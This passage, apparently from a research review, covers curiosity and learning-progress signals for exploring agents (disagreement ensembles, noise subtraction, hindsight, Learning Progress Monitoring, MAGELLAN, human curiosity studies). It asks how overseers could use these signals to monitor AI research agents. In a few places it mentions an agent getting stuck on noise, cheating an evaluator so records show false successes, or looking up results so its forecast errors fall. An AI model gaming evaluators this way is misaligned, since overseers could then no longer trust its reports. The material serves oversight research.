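If five models learn to predict a coin that gives 0 or 1, one might predict 0.75 and another 0.25 after a few flips, so their disagreement is large. After a thousand flips, all five predict about 0.5. Their disagreement has almost vanished, but each model's average squared error is still 0.25.

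The researchers confirmed this with images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough examples, the disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, but prediction error stayed higher after a 1 than after a 0. In the maze with a television and a remote control, the agent rewarded for disagreement also outperformed one rewarded for prediction error.

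Disagreement is also useful for monitoring because it doesn't depend on an experiment's outcome. An overseer could use it to judge whether the experiment is likely to be informative before the agent runs it.

The weakness of ensemble disagreement is that the models need enough examples to settle on the average. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' tests, an ensemble handled the noise in Minigrid but not in Super Mario Bros. or Space Invaders, where an added action replaced the next frame with random photographs. Random pixels reduced its performance even more than photographs did. They attribute these failures to the very large number of new states the noise source produces, which makes disagreement a poor estimate of reducible uncertainty.

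The opposite error is also possible. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, note that the models in an ensemble often converge on the same outputs too early. This would be a particular concern if five copies of the same language model were asked to forecast an experiment, because they share their training and could agree on a wrong answer that the experiment would have corrected.

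### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method, the aleatoric mapping agent, estimates the noise directly. Its network predicts both the next image, *μ*, and how far each pixel is likely to be from that prediction, expressed as a variance *σ*². For one pixel with true value *s*, the reward is

*r* = (*s* − *μ*)² − *η* *σ*²,

where *η* sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. The network learns by minimizing

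(*s* − *μ*)² / *σ*² + *λ* log *σ*².

The first term penalizes variances that are too small, and the second penalizes variances that are too large. If the average squared error is *e*, the total is lowest at *σ*² = *e*/*λ*. With *λ* and *η* both equal to 1, the predicted variance therefore settles at the average error, and the reward on pure noise averages zero.

In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, this agent did better than all the alternatives when it could trigger the television. Without the television, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features still did better. In Bank Heist, the agent learned an odd strategy of robbing no banks, which kept the police from chasing its car and let it explore for a very long time. Of five runs, two explored well, two explored extremely well, and one stopped exploring.

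The results depend heavily on *λ*, which the designer has to choose. The table gives the number of new states visited in Minigrid (with *η* = 1) and the greatest distance covered in Super Mario Bros. (with *η* = 2).

| Environment | *λ* | Without television | With television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| Minigrid | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| Minigrid | 10 | 44 | 3 |
| Mario | 0.1 | 598 | 641 |
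| Mario | 1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 10 | 1,092 | 451 |

Changing *λ* from 0.1 to 1 in Minigrid reduces the agent's performance slightly without the television and almost to nothing with it. Anyone who tuned the method in an environment without noise could easily miss this. In Mario, the setting that performed best without the television performed worst with it.

A more basic problem is that the predicted variance follows the size of the error, whatever its cause. If a perfectly regular event has an average error of 0.5 because the model hasn't learned it yet, the network can learn to predict that error, and the reward disappears while there is still something to discover. The method works when the image prediction improves faster than the network learns to predict its errors. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the method will cleanly separate errors caused by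 noise from errors caused by incomplete learning, and that estimates of noise become less reliable as the agent moves into unfamiliar territory.

### Explaining an outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues start with the example of a bet on a die. Someone who bets on a 6 and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can infer afterward that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which under the rules made the loss certain. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't make this inference and might learn something by betting again. They therefore measure an agent's understanding by how well it can account for an outcome after seeing it.

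One network looks at the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary *z* of whatever was unpredictable. Another network then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the situation, the action and *z*. The reward is

*r* = *w* × (reconstruction error) + (dependence of *z* on the situation and action),

where *w* is a weight. Both parts are necessary. Without the second, *z* could simply be a copy of the outcome, and the reconstruction would be perfect even if the agent understood nothing. The second part penalizes the networks for putting anything into *z* that the agent could have predicted from the situation and its action. In practice a further network estimates this dependence by learning to tell real combinations of situation, action and *z* from mismatched ones.

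Jarrett and colleagues proved that, if *w* is large enough, this reward is never smaller than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's model and the real world. The reward also falls to zero once the networks are optimal, provided they can represent the world exactly. Ordinary prediction error is also never smaller than this divergence, but it never falls to zero on noise.

The researchers added the method to BYOL-Explore, an existing agent that seeks out observations whose learned features it predicts poorly. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no reward from the game, the original agent made almost no progress, while the new version explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so the method did not obviously reduce performance. On the ten hardest Atari games for exploration, the new version did better on most, but these comparisons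 used only one run per game.

### Noise the agent can summon

Jarrett and colleagues' experiments also show how much it matters whether the agent controls the noise. They placed agents in a maze with four markers to find and tested two ways of covering the agent's view with random pixels. In one version, the pixels appeared on a quarter of the frames regardless of what the agent did. In the other, they appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing.

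BYOL-Explore did worse with the random layer than without it. When it could trigger the layer itself, it got stuck immediately and repeated the same action endlessly. Random network distillation also did much worse when it could trigger the noise than with the random layer. The random layer always left three quarters of its frames clean, but an agent that can trigger noise can fill all of them with it. The hindsight version did as well in both conditions as it did without noise.

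Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose exploring a new room gives a reward of 1 and noise adds 2. If the noise is everywhere, exploring gives 3 and standing still gives 2, so the agent explores. If the noise comes only from pressing a button, exploring gives 1 and pressing the button gives 2, so the agent presses the button.

Whether noise can trap an agent depends on whether the agent's choices affect how much noise it receives. Mavor-Parker and colleagues regard sticky actions as noise that can't trap an agent, because the repeats happen whatever it chooses. But the agent in Montezuma's Revenge did get trapped, by going to the boundary between rooms, where a repeat had the largest visible effect. In a simulation described in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024), some agents rewarded for prediction error walked in circles to keep watching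 walls that changed at random, even though they didn't cause the changes.

A research agent has many sources of noise to choose from. It can rerun a recipe with new seeds or ask a language-model judge to grade the same answer again, as often as its budget allows. An overseer therefore learns more from the forecasting error for each kind of action, and how often the agent chooses it, than from the average error across the whole run. Large errors everywhere suggest a poor forecaster or a noisy evaluator. If the errors stay large for one kind of action and the agent keeps returning to it, that looks much more like capture by noise, as with the noisy TV. Some repetition is good practice, however, because an agent needs several runs of the same recipe to find out how noisy its scores are.

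It is also possible to limit the damage without identifying the noise. *BAMDP Shaping* gives a curiosity bonus of the form

*F*ₜ = *γ* *φ*(*h*ₜ) − *φ*(*h*ₜ₋₁),

where *h*ₜ is everything the agent has experienced up to time *t*, *γ* is the discount factor, and *φ* is a score for that experience that can never fall or exceed a fixed limit. When the bonuses are added up with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, and in the long run the total is −*φ*(*h*₀) whatever the agent does. The paper proves that an agent with such a bonus can't settle permanently on behavior that earns the bonus at the expense of the real reward, though it may still waste time before it settles. A research agent's overseer could get a similar effect by setting a maximum number of reruns per recipe.

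### How the defences have held up

None of these defences has solved the problem. In 2025, Hou and colleagues still called exploration around noisy TVs an open problem, and in one of their tests the four older methods lost between 33% and 86% of their coverage when the agent could trigger noise. Hou and colleagues did not test Curiosity in Hindsight. Ensembles still take a lot of computation, and *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) leaves them out of its comparison because they require several models of the world instead of one.

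All of this evidence comes from fairly small networks that learned from images or simple grids and received the signal as a reward. Monitoring a research agent should be easier, because the result of a training run is often a single score, and its noise is easier to estimate than the noise in thousands of pixels. Ten runs of the same recipe are enough to estimate the score's standard deviation to within about 25%. In the earlier example, the forecasts had an expected squared error of 9, of which variation between seeds accounted for 1. An overseer who measured both could conclude that a better forecaster could remove about 8, but could not tell whether this agent could become that forecaster.

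## Experiments with agents rewarded for learning progress

The defences in the last section start from surprise or novelty and then try to remove the noise. Learning progress shouldn't need that step. Several groups have proposed practical ways to compute it from changes in a model's errors, in its parameters or in an agent's rate of success at its goals.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

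Hou and colleagues use two networks in their method, Learning Progress Monitoring. The dynamics model predicts the next image from the current image and the agent's action, and the agent retrains it at regular intervals. The error model looks at the same image and action and predicts how large an error the dynamics model would have made before its latest update. It learns this from a short queue of recent errors, which held 100 entries in the maze experiments. After each action, the agent computes the reward

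*r*ₜⁱ = *g*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *ε*ₜ.

Both terms are logarithms of mean squared errors. The first, *g*, is the error model's prediction for observation *o*ₜ and action *a*ₜ, and *ε*ₜ is the current dynamics model's actual error. The reward is zero until the queue is full.

If the error model predicts an error of 0.50 in some corridor and the updated dynamics model's error is 0.40, the reward is ln 0.50 − ln 0.40, or about 0.22. A fall from 0.050 to 0.040 gives the same reward, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the errors.

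The error model has learned to expect an error of 1 when the agent watches static. One frame may give an error of 0.80 and a reward of 0.22, and the next an error of 1.25 and a reward of −0.22. A single frame whose error is low by chance therefore earns as much as real improvement in the corridor. The two can be distinguished only by averaging the reward over many frames, which gives zero for static.

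The design closely resembles Schmidhuber's from 1991, but it rewards the difference between the old expected error and the new model's actual error, rather than the change in expected error.

### Does the reward follow information gain?

In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their theorem proves a weaker relationship. Monotone normally means that when one quantity rises, the other never falls. If the reward were monotone in this sense, an overseer could compare the rewards from two stretches of a run and know which had taught the learner more.

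It concerns an idealized learner with a prior *p*(*θ*) over the possible settings *θ* of its model. The noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one observation to the next, and the probability of the data *D* depends on *θ* only through the mean squared error:

log *p*(*D* | *θ*) = −*c* log MSE(*θ*) + constant.

In the standard case, *c* is half the number of observations. The learner picks a setting *θ*_D that explains the data at least as well as its posterior beliefs do on average, a condition that the best-fitting setting always meets. The reward is

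*r* = E_prior[log MSE(*θ*)] − log MSE(*θ*_D).

Hou and colleagues prove that *r* ≥ IG/*c*, where IG is the information gain in natural units. They also prove that *r* is zero when IG is zero, and that the converse holds under a mild further condition.

Rearranging the proof shows how loose the bound can be:

*c* *r* − IG = {log *p*(*D* | *θ*_D) − E_posterior[log *p*(*D* | *θ*)]} + {log *p*(*D*) − E_prior[log *p*(*D* | *θ*)]}.

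Neither term in braces can be negative, which establishes the bound. But both vary with the data. The second becomes very large when a setting the learner had considered possible fits the data very badly, even if ruling out that setting doesn't answer the main question.

In an invented example of this consequence, a learner gives equal probability to three models, A, B and C, and then sees one of two batches of ten observations, so that *c* = 5.

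| Batch | MSE of A | MSE of B | MSE of C | Information gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.58 bits | 1.54 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.56 bits | 0.92 |

The first batch rules out C and leaves A and B tied. The second leaves A as almost the only candidate, so the learner gains far more information from it but receives a smaller reward. The reward therefore does not always increase with information gain, even when all the theorem's assumptions hold.

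The remaining result is useful but one-sided, because a reward of exactly zero means the learner gained no information, while a high reward may come with a lot of information or a little. Small rewards also become harder to interpret as data accumulate, because *c* grows. With 1,000 observations, a reward of 0.01 is compatible with an information gain of up to 5 natural units, or about 7 bits.

A simpler design would save the old dynamics model and compare it with the new one on the same observation. Hou and colleagues argue against this with a second theorem. Its counterexample is an old setting that fits the data better than *θ*_D, which makes the reward negative, but no such setting exists if *θ*_D is the best-fitting one, as they recommend. The case where the old setting happens to equal *θ*_D does support their conclusion, because the direct comparison then gives zero even though the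 data may have ruled out many other settings.

Neither theorem matches the algorithm exactly, because both average over every model in the prior, whereas the error model averages the recent errors of one network. An overseer who can save old versions of the network may prefer the direct comparison because it cancels much of the noise.

### Results with noise

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems that the method copes with noise. One used the handwritten-digit task from the disagreement study, where the digit after a 1 is random and the other transition is predictable. The learning-progress reward was similar for both transitions from the start and fell to about zero after about 150 training steps. The reward of the aleatoric mapping agent, which subtracts predicted noise, took about 400 steps to fall that far, and for part of that time it would have drawn an agent toward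 the random digits.

The random digits probably earned some learning-progress reward at first because the model was still learning what an average digit looks like. So for the first 150 steps, the signal didn't show which transition was fully learnable.

In the maze experiment, agents explored three rooms with 2,176 places to visit and received only an intrinsic reward. Hou and colleagues ran each method ten times in three versions of the maze. Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest coverage in two of them, visiting 1,434 places when a wall displayed random pixels and 1,340 when an idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

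The result for the maze without noise is less clear, because the paper's text and a figure caption conflict. Hou and colleagues write that their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, had the highest coverage in all environments, with an average of 1,347.6 places. The caption of the matching figure ranks EDT first in the noise-free maze, with 1,276.1 places. EDT rewards observations unlike those from earlier in the same episode. If 1,347.6 is the average over the three versions of the maze, Learning Progress Monitoring visited about 1,269 places without noise, seven fewer than EDT. That gap is too small to mean much, but the method did not have the highest coverage in every version.

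In three Atari games, agents also received the game's score as a reward. They played each game with and without idle actions that displayed random photographs, and Learning Progress Monitoring did best in four of the six settings. Adding these actions lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, another method that rewards unfamiliar observations, scored highest in Space Invaders without these actions and zero with them.

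In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 40 to 50 million. The agent's intrinsic reward curve is the most interesting one for an overseer. The reward fell as the agent exhausted the rooms it knew, then jumped when it reached a new region at around 20 million steps. An overseer would hope to see the same pattern in a research run, although a novelty signal would probably have jumped at the same point.

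### The price without noise

Mountain Car is a small control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hou and colleagues divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many of them each method visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and returned random readings.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
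|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |

Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring came fifth of seven, almost 15 points behind the ensemble. With noise it came first, 6 points ahead of the ensemble, but that lead is uncertain. Each figure is an average of five runs, and Learning Progress Monitoring's runs with noise had a spread of 14.6 points. If that is a standard deviation, the lead has a standard error of about 7 points. The inverse-dynamics agent's drop from 91% to 13% is far too large to be due to chance.

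The disadvantage of Learning Progress Monitoring varies between environments. In a grid world where lava kills the agent, it did about as well as prediction error with inverse-dynamics features, and both clearly beat the other methods. In the noise-free maze, it trailed EDT by at most a few places. Still, a designer who knows that an environment contains no noise has little reason to choose it.

This loss of exploration affects an agent that the signal steers. An overseer who only reads the signal avoids it, but needs many results to measure a small gain.

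### Reading progress from the parameters

Blad and colleagues look for learning in the parameters rather than the loss, because the loss can plateau while learning continues. Their method, Gradient-Momentum Coupling, compares the gradient of an observation with the momentum, which is a running average of recent gradients. The gradient gives the direction and strength with which the observation would push each parameter. Learnable structure tends to push parameters in the same direction repeatedly, whereas the pushes from noise cancel. For example, pushes of +1, +1, +1 and +1 average 1, while equally strong pushes of +1, −1, +1 and −1 average 0.

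The reward for an observation is

*r* = (1/√*d*) Σᵢ |*g*ᵢ *m*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ|,

where *d* is the number of parameters, *g*ᵢ is the gradient for parameter *i*, *m*ᵢ is its momentum, and *s*ᵢ is a scale that keeps parameters with large gradients from dominating. Because of the absolute value, an observation that opposes the current direction of change counts as much as one that reinforces it. In the main experiments each new batch of data contributed 0.1% to the running average, so the momentum reflected roughly the last thousand batches.

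To control the noise precisely, Blad and colleagues trained a network to label images from ten classes, which they split into groups of one, two, three and four. For each image the network received, the program drew a label at random from the classes in that image's group. This gave the four groups label noise of 0%, 50%, 67% and 75%, and the network could do no better than guess within the group. A second network chose which group the first would practice on next and received the signal under test as its reward.

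When that reward was prediction error, the second network chose the noisiest group far more often than the others. On everyday photographs, total loss over training was 23% higher than with random choice. When the reward was Gradient-Momentum Coupling, the second network chose all the groups about equally, and total loss was 1% lower than with random choice.

The learner no longer got stuck on noise, which is a good result for a reward but a less impressive one for a monitor. The signal led to about as much practice on labels that were 75% noise as on labels with none, so it barely separated them. After the network had learned what it could, the signal even slightly favored the noisy groups. Blad and colleagues trace this to the formula, which multiplies momentum by gradients. By then the momentum is close to zero for every group, but the gradients are close to zero only for the noise-free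 group, so that group has the smallest product. A mastered task therefore scores lower than noise, as it can when the signal is the absolute change in loss.

In a second test, the program scrambled the labels once and kept them fixed, so the network could memorize them. Prediction error led the learner to the groups with the largest loss, while Gradient-Momentum Coupling led it to those whose loss was falling fastest. In one arrangement, one group was easy at first but hard to master. The learner practiced it briefly at the start, moved on, and returned to it at about epoch 35 (the 35th round of training), when it had little left to learn from the other groups.

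This sensible order did not make learning faster. On photographs, the total loss was 1% higher than with random choice. On handwritten digits it was 4% lower, but with prediction error it was 8% lower, so the older signal again did better when there was no noise. The absolute change in a group's average loss produced the same order of practice on the photographs, but its estimates varied so much between epochs that the total loss was 14% higher than with random choice.

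Gradient-Momentum Coupling has two limits as a way to detect spurious progress. In the second test, the network learned only arbitrary labels, and the signal counted this as learning. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't separate useful learning from memorization, so a network that was memorizing leaked test answers would presumably also score well. The signal also ranked the groups in the same order as a simple change in loss did, so the experiments did not test the case that motivated it, in which the loss stalls while the network is still learning. Blad and colleagues leave that for future work.

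The method succeeded most clearly in a chain of small rooms with closed doors, where the only task reward was for reaching a goal in the last room. The agent saw only a small area in front of it, so turning brought things into view that its model couldn't predict, however long it trained. Inverse-dynamics features don't remove this noise, because the new view helps to identify the turn.

Blad and colleagues changed only that agent's reward, from prediction error to Gradient-Momentum Coupling. They ran each version 50 times with two, three, four and six rooms. With six rooms, an agent without a curiosity reward never reached the goal. The prediction-error agent did hardly better and spent the great majority of its steps turning, while the agent rewarded with Gradient-Momentum Coupling still solved the task. With two rooms, where the goal is easy to find, the prediction-error agent finished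 slightly below the agent without a curiosity reward.

### A language model that predicts its own competence

Both methods measure how well a network predicts or labels its inputs. For an agent built on a language model, it may be more natural to measure how often it succeeds at its goals and whether that rate is rising. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MAGELLAN* with Flan-T5, a model with 248 million parameters, very small by current standards.

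The agent learned by trial and error in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. Each goal combines an instruction with the objects in the scene. The simplest instruction is to grasp something. To grow a plant, the agent must carry water to a seed. To grow a herbivore, it must then carry the plant to a baby animal. To grow a carnivore, it must also feed the grown herbivore to another baby animal. The whole sequence takes at least ten actions. Gaven and colleagues made 80% of the goals impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water. Achievable carnivore goals made up 0.1% of the total, or about 30 in 25,000.

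An agent that picks goals at random wastes most of its time in such a world. It would do better to practice where it is improving, but that requires tracking its success rate on every goal. Testing all 25,000 goals once per 1,000 practice episodes would take 25 test episodes for each episode of practice. Recording results only on the goals the agent practices needs no extra test episodes, but it misses the effect of practice on similar goals. Researchers often solve this by grouping goals by hand, which works only if they know the right groups in advance.

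MAGELLAN instead trains a second version of the language model to act as an estimator. It reads the goal and the scene and outputs a probability *C*(*g*) that the agent will succeed at goal *g*. The program trains it on the agent's latest 5,000 attempts, each marked as a success or a failure, and saves its last 100 versions. Learning progress on a goal is

LP(*g*) = |*C*_now(*g*) − *C*_old(*g*)|,

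where *C*_old is the oldest saved version. If the old version gave the agent a 10% chance of growing a carrot and the current one gives it 35%, progress is 0.25. The agent then picks goals in proportion to their progress, apart from a share of random choices that shrinks from 100% to 20%.

Because both versions judge the same goal, a switch to easier goals doesn't look like improvement. The estimator also works from the meaning of the text, so success at growing carrots can raise its estimate for growing tomatoes, even if the agent has never tried it.

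Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. Among the methods without hand-made goal groups, only MAGELLAN reached a 90% success rate in every category. The method with hand-made groups learned faster because one group held all the impossible goals, so it could quickly learn to avoid them, whereas MAGELLAN kept picking them when it chose goals at random.

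On goals that the agent had never practiced, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the hand-made groups. A method that tracked only practiced goals assumed zero competence on all new ones and was off by 0.53. MAGELLAN's error varied widely between categories. It was 0.01 for grasping and largest, at 0.30, for carnivores, the hardest skill and the last one the agent learned. MAGELLAN overestimated the agent's competence on those goals.

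Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals at different points in training. When the agent was improving quickly on carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and performed as well as the hand-made groups. When the agent had mastered two categories and was making no progress on the others, the signal was zero everywhere, so it couldn't be used to choose what to try next. The researchers advise against generalizing their findings to open-ended learning in the real world because they used a small model in a tightly controlled setting.

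*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, a later study by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), raises a more basic doubt about what such an estimator learns. They trained ten open-weight language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at only 0.04 with their accuracy. Afterward, the correlation was 0.73 on held-out topics, though part of the gain may come from reading the prediction from the model's internal activity instead of asking for a number.

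Much of that success came from an indirect cue, the model's consistency, meaning how strongly it favors a single answer, whether or not it is right. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data but followed consistency on questions farther away. One model trained on medical questions made predictions that correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It strongly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues also found that models learned to track consistency early in training, and accuracy only later and only for familiar kinds of questions.

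A research agent works mostly on questions far from any training data. If a competence estimator tracks consistency on these questions, an agent's estimated competence would rise as it slowly settled on a wrong explanation, and the difference between old and new estimates would register as learning progress. Nobody has yet tested this in a research run, but a monitor ought to catch this sort of false progress.

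### What a monitor would need from each method

Gradient-Momentum Coupling is the hardest of these methods to apply because it requires the gradient of each observation in a network that is still training. This usually rules out the research agent's own language model. An overseer could apply the method to the networks that the agent trains in its experiments, but the signal would then show whether those networks are learning, and they may learn well even if the agent discovers nothing.

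Learning Progress Monitoring does not need access to the agent's weights. If the agent forecasts each result, an overseer can fit an error model to the record of past forecasts and compare the error it predicts with the latest actual error. However, a research run may provide too few measurements. The maze agents took 50,000 steps per episode, while the ten-week Dublin run had about 150 jobs. If the monitor had needed to fill a queue of 100 errors first, it would have produced no signal until two thirds of the Dublin run was over.

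MAGELLAN needs a defined set of goals and a clear record of success or failure on each. Its estimator uses only text and outcomes, so an overseer should be able to train one for an agent whose weights the overseer cannot access. The overseer would still need to adjust the weights of the estimator's own language model, because when Gaven and colleagues froze that model and trained only a small network on top, the agent never got beyond growing plants. Research rarely provides thousands of attempts at comparable goals, since an agent may try each idea once. If the agent has found a way to cheat the evaluator, the record will contain false successes, and the estimator will learn to predict those.

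It is easier to measure progress repeatedly on a small, fixed set of tasks. *Energy Weighted Learning Progress Guided Interleaved Multi-Task Learning* (Say, Ada and colleagues, 2025) used only three, which involved predicting what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes, hits or stacks objects. The program fitted a straight line to the last five errors on each task and usually trained next on the task whose errors were falling fastest. A slope fitted to five points is a rough estimate. If the errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the slope has a standard error of 0.32 per step.

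An overseer could do something similar by asking a research agent to forecast the results of the same set of experiments every few days. This doesn't require access to the agent's weights, but the agent must not be able to look up the results. Otherwise its notes would soon contain the answers, and its forecast errors would fall because it had copied them.

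## Experiments on how people and language models choose what to learn

The agents in the last section followed a learning signal that a designer had built in. A research agent based on an ordinary language model usually has no such signal and decides for itself what to try next. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that some automated research systems rely on these decisions because their builders assume that language models have absorbed people's sense of what is interesting. That sense would help only if people are good at noticing where they are learning and language models choose as people do.

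### Four families of monsters

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the choices of 382 people in an online guessing game. On each turn, a player picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw one of its monsters, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, which decided the answer. The next family added an irrelevant feature, and in the hardest learnable family the answer depended on two features together. In the last family the answers were random, so nobody could learn them.

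Everyone practiced each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal. Every player earned $1 regardless of performance.

Players who expected a test learned more, with 45% mastering all three learnable families, compared with 28% of players without a goal. But those who expected a test chose the random family 37% of the time, more often than any other family. Players without a goal chose it 23% of the time and preferred the easiest family.

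To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues assigned each family a value,

*U* = *a* × *P* + *b* × *L*,

where *P* is the player's success rate over the last 15 guesses in that family and *L* is learning progress, the absolute difference between the success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those guesses. A player with 11 correct guesses out of 15, including 6 of the first ten and 8 of the last nine, has a success rate of 0.73 and progress of 0.29. The higher a family's value, the more likely the player is to choose it. The researchers fitted the weights *a* and *b* to each player separately.

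This mixture predicted choices better than success or progress alone for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Its average fit corresponds to giving the family a player chose a probability of about 38%, compared with 25% for random choice. So the mixture is the best of the models compared, but it leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

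In *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021) tried more combinations on 159 of the players without a goal, using four signals: success, the variance of the feedback, and the recent change in each. The combination that was most often best contained success and the recent changes in success and variance. Models with a single signal could reproduce simple habits, such as staying with the easiest family, but not the best learners' tendency to give more time to harder families.

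### What the choices show about self-monitoring

These results show that recent changes in success help to predict what people choose, but not that most people seek out progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 for players without a goal and 0.06 for players with one, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. Many players must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to avoid families in which their success rate was changing.

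The formula also counts luck as progress. A player who guesses at random gets half the answers right, but the two success rates still differ by about 14 percentage points on average, while a mastered family scores zero. A player who follows the formula therefore has little reason to leave the random family. The same bias made the absolute change in error a poor signal for artificial agents.

Even so, Ten and colleagues found that 64% of players whose choices mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of players who were mainly drawn to low success rates. However, the researchers grouped the players afterward, using the same choices they wanted to explain. Nobody can do better than chance in the random family, so players drawn to low success rates were bound to end up there.

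Researchers also can't easily tell which quantity people track. When answers are either right or wrong, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so all four signals in the follow-up come from the same record of right and wrong answers. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that learning-progress theory doesn't specify a single mechanism. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) calls for new experiments to distinguish between the competing definitions.

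People's choices about when to give up on something provide better evidence that they notice their own progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) had 55 people guess where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. The characters differed in how widely their positions scattered and how often their usual spot moved. Learning progress, which the researchers estimated with a model of each person's guesses, helped predict when people left one character for another. Novelty had no clear effect on when they left, but it influenced which character they chose next.

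People may respond to progress without being able to report it. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, 2014), people chose among short computer games. According to Poli and colleagues, the players' reports of how much they had improved were unrelated to what they chose next. People also don't reliably stop when there is nothing to learn. In *Individual Differences in Learning and Cessation Predict Academic Performance*, many college students kept trying until they ran out of attempts, although some of the problems had no solution.

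### Fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, gave people a task similar to a noisy TV. Participants saw a picture with three disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. Six pictures formed a path to a cash reward, and wrong turns led to two trap pictures, from which people had to start the path again. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random picture from a set of 50 that contained no reward. From any picture in the set, two disks led to another random picture in the set and the third led back to the path.

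The participants had to find a reward five times. They knew that there were three rewards, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that the path would almost always lead to the same one. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding the 2-franc reward, 19 the 3-franc reward and 17 the 4-franc reward.

People who had found only 2 francs searched longest and spent the largest share of their time among the random pictures. Their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who had already found the 4-franc reward also kept visiting the random pictures, though they had nothing more to gain. Poor memory doesn't explain this well, because 30 of the 57 could afterward draw the whole path from the traps to the last picture.

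The researchers then compared simulated learners that differed only in their intrinsic reward.

| Signal | Reward for reaching a picture | What happens among the random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Negative logarithm of the picture's share of all visits so far | Stays high, because each picture remains rare |
| Surprise | Negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to that picture after that click | Stays high, because the next picture is unpredictable |
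| Information gain | Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's old and new estimates of where the click leads | Fades as the estimates settle |

Another version had no intrinsic reward. Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty version described behavior best, both overall and within each reward group, and the information-gain version came second. The novelty version predicted over 40% of individual clicks in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

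The random pictures stay novel because this measure depends on relative frequency. If someone spends half their time among the 50 random pictures, each gets 1% of the visits, and visiting one gives a reward of 4.6 (using natural logarithms). If they divide the other half evenly among the eight path and trap pictures, visiting one of those gives 2.8. The gap doesn't shrink however long the person continues this way.

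Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that their model, with its 27 adjustable parameters, is better seen as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The conflict between the monster game and the picture game is mostly superficial, because the games put people in different situations. People appeared to follow progress in the monster game and to seek novelty in the picture game, even when it was only noise. Monster players got feedback after each guess, so they could track their success rate, while people in the picture game got no feedback until they reached a reward. The random monsters could not hide a better reward, but the random pictures might have, so a person with only 2 francs had good reason to search among the pictures, at least at first.

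Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their result for information gain to extend to measures of progress, since both fade with experience, but they didn't test learning progress separately. Ten and colleagues added familiarity to their model in a supplementary analysis, and success and progress still mattered.

Players of the monster game who expected a test chose the random family more often than players without a goal. In the other game, people who hoped for a larger reward spent more time among the random pictures. These results matter for research agents because the agents usually have an ambitious goal and don't know in advance which questions have answers.

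### Progress before the first success

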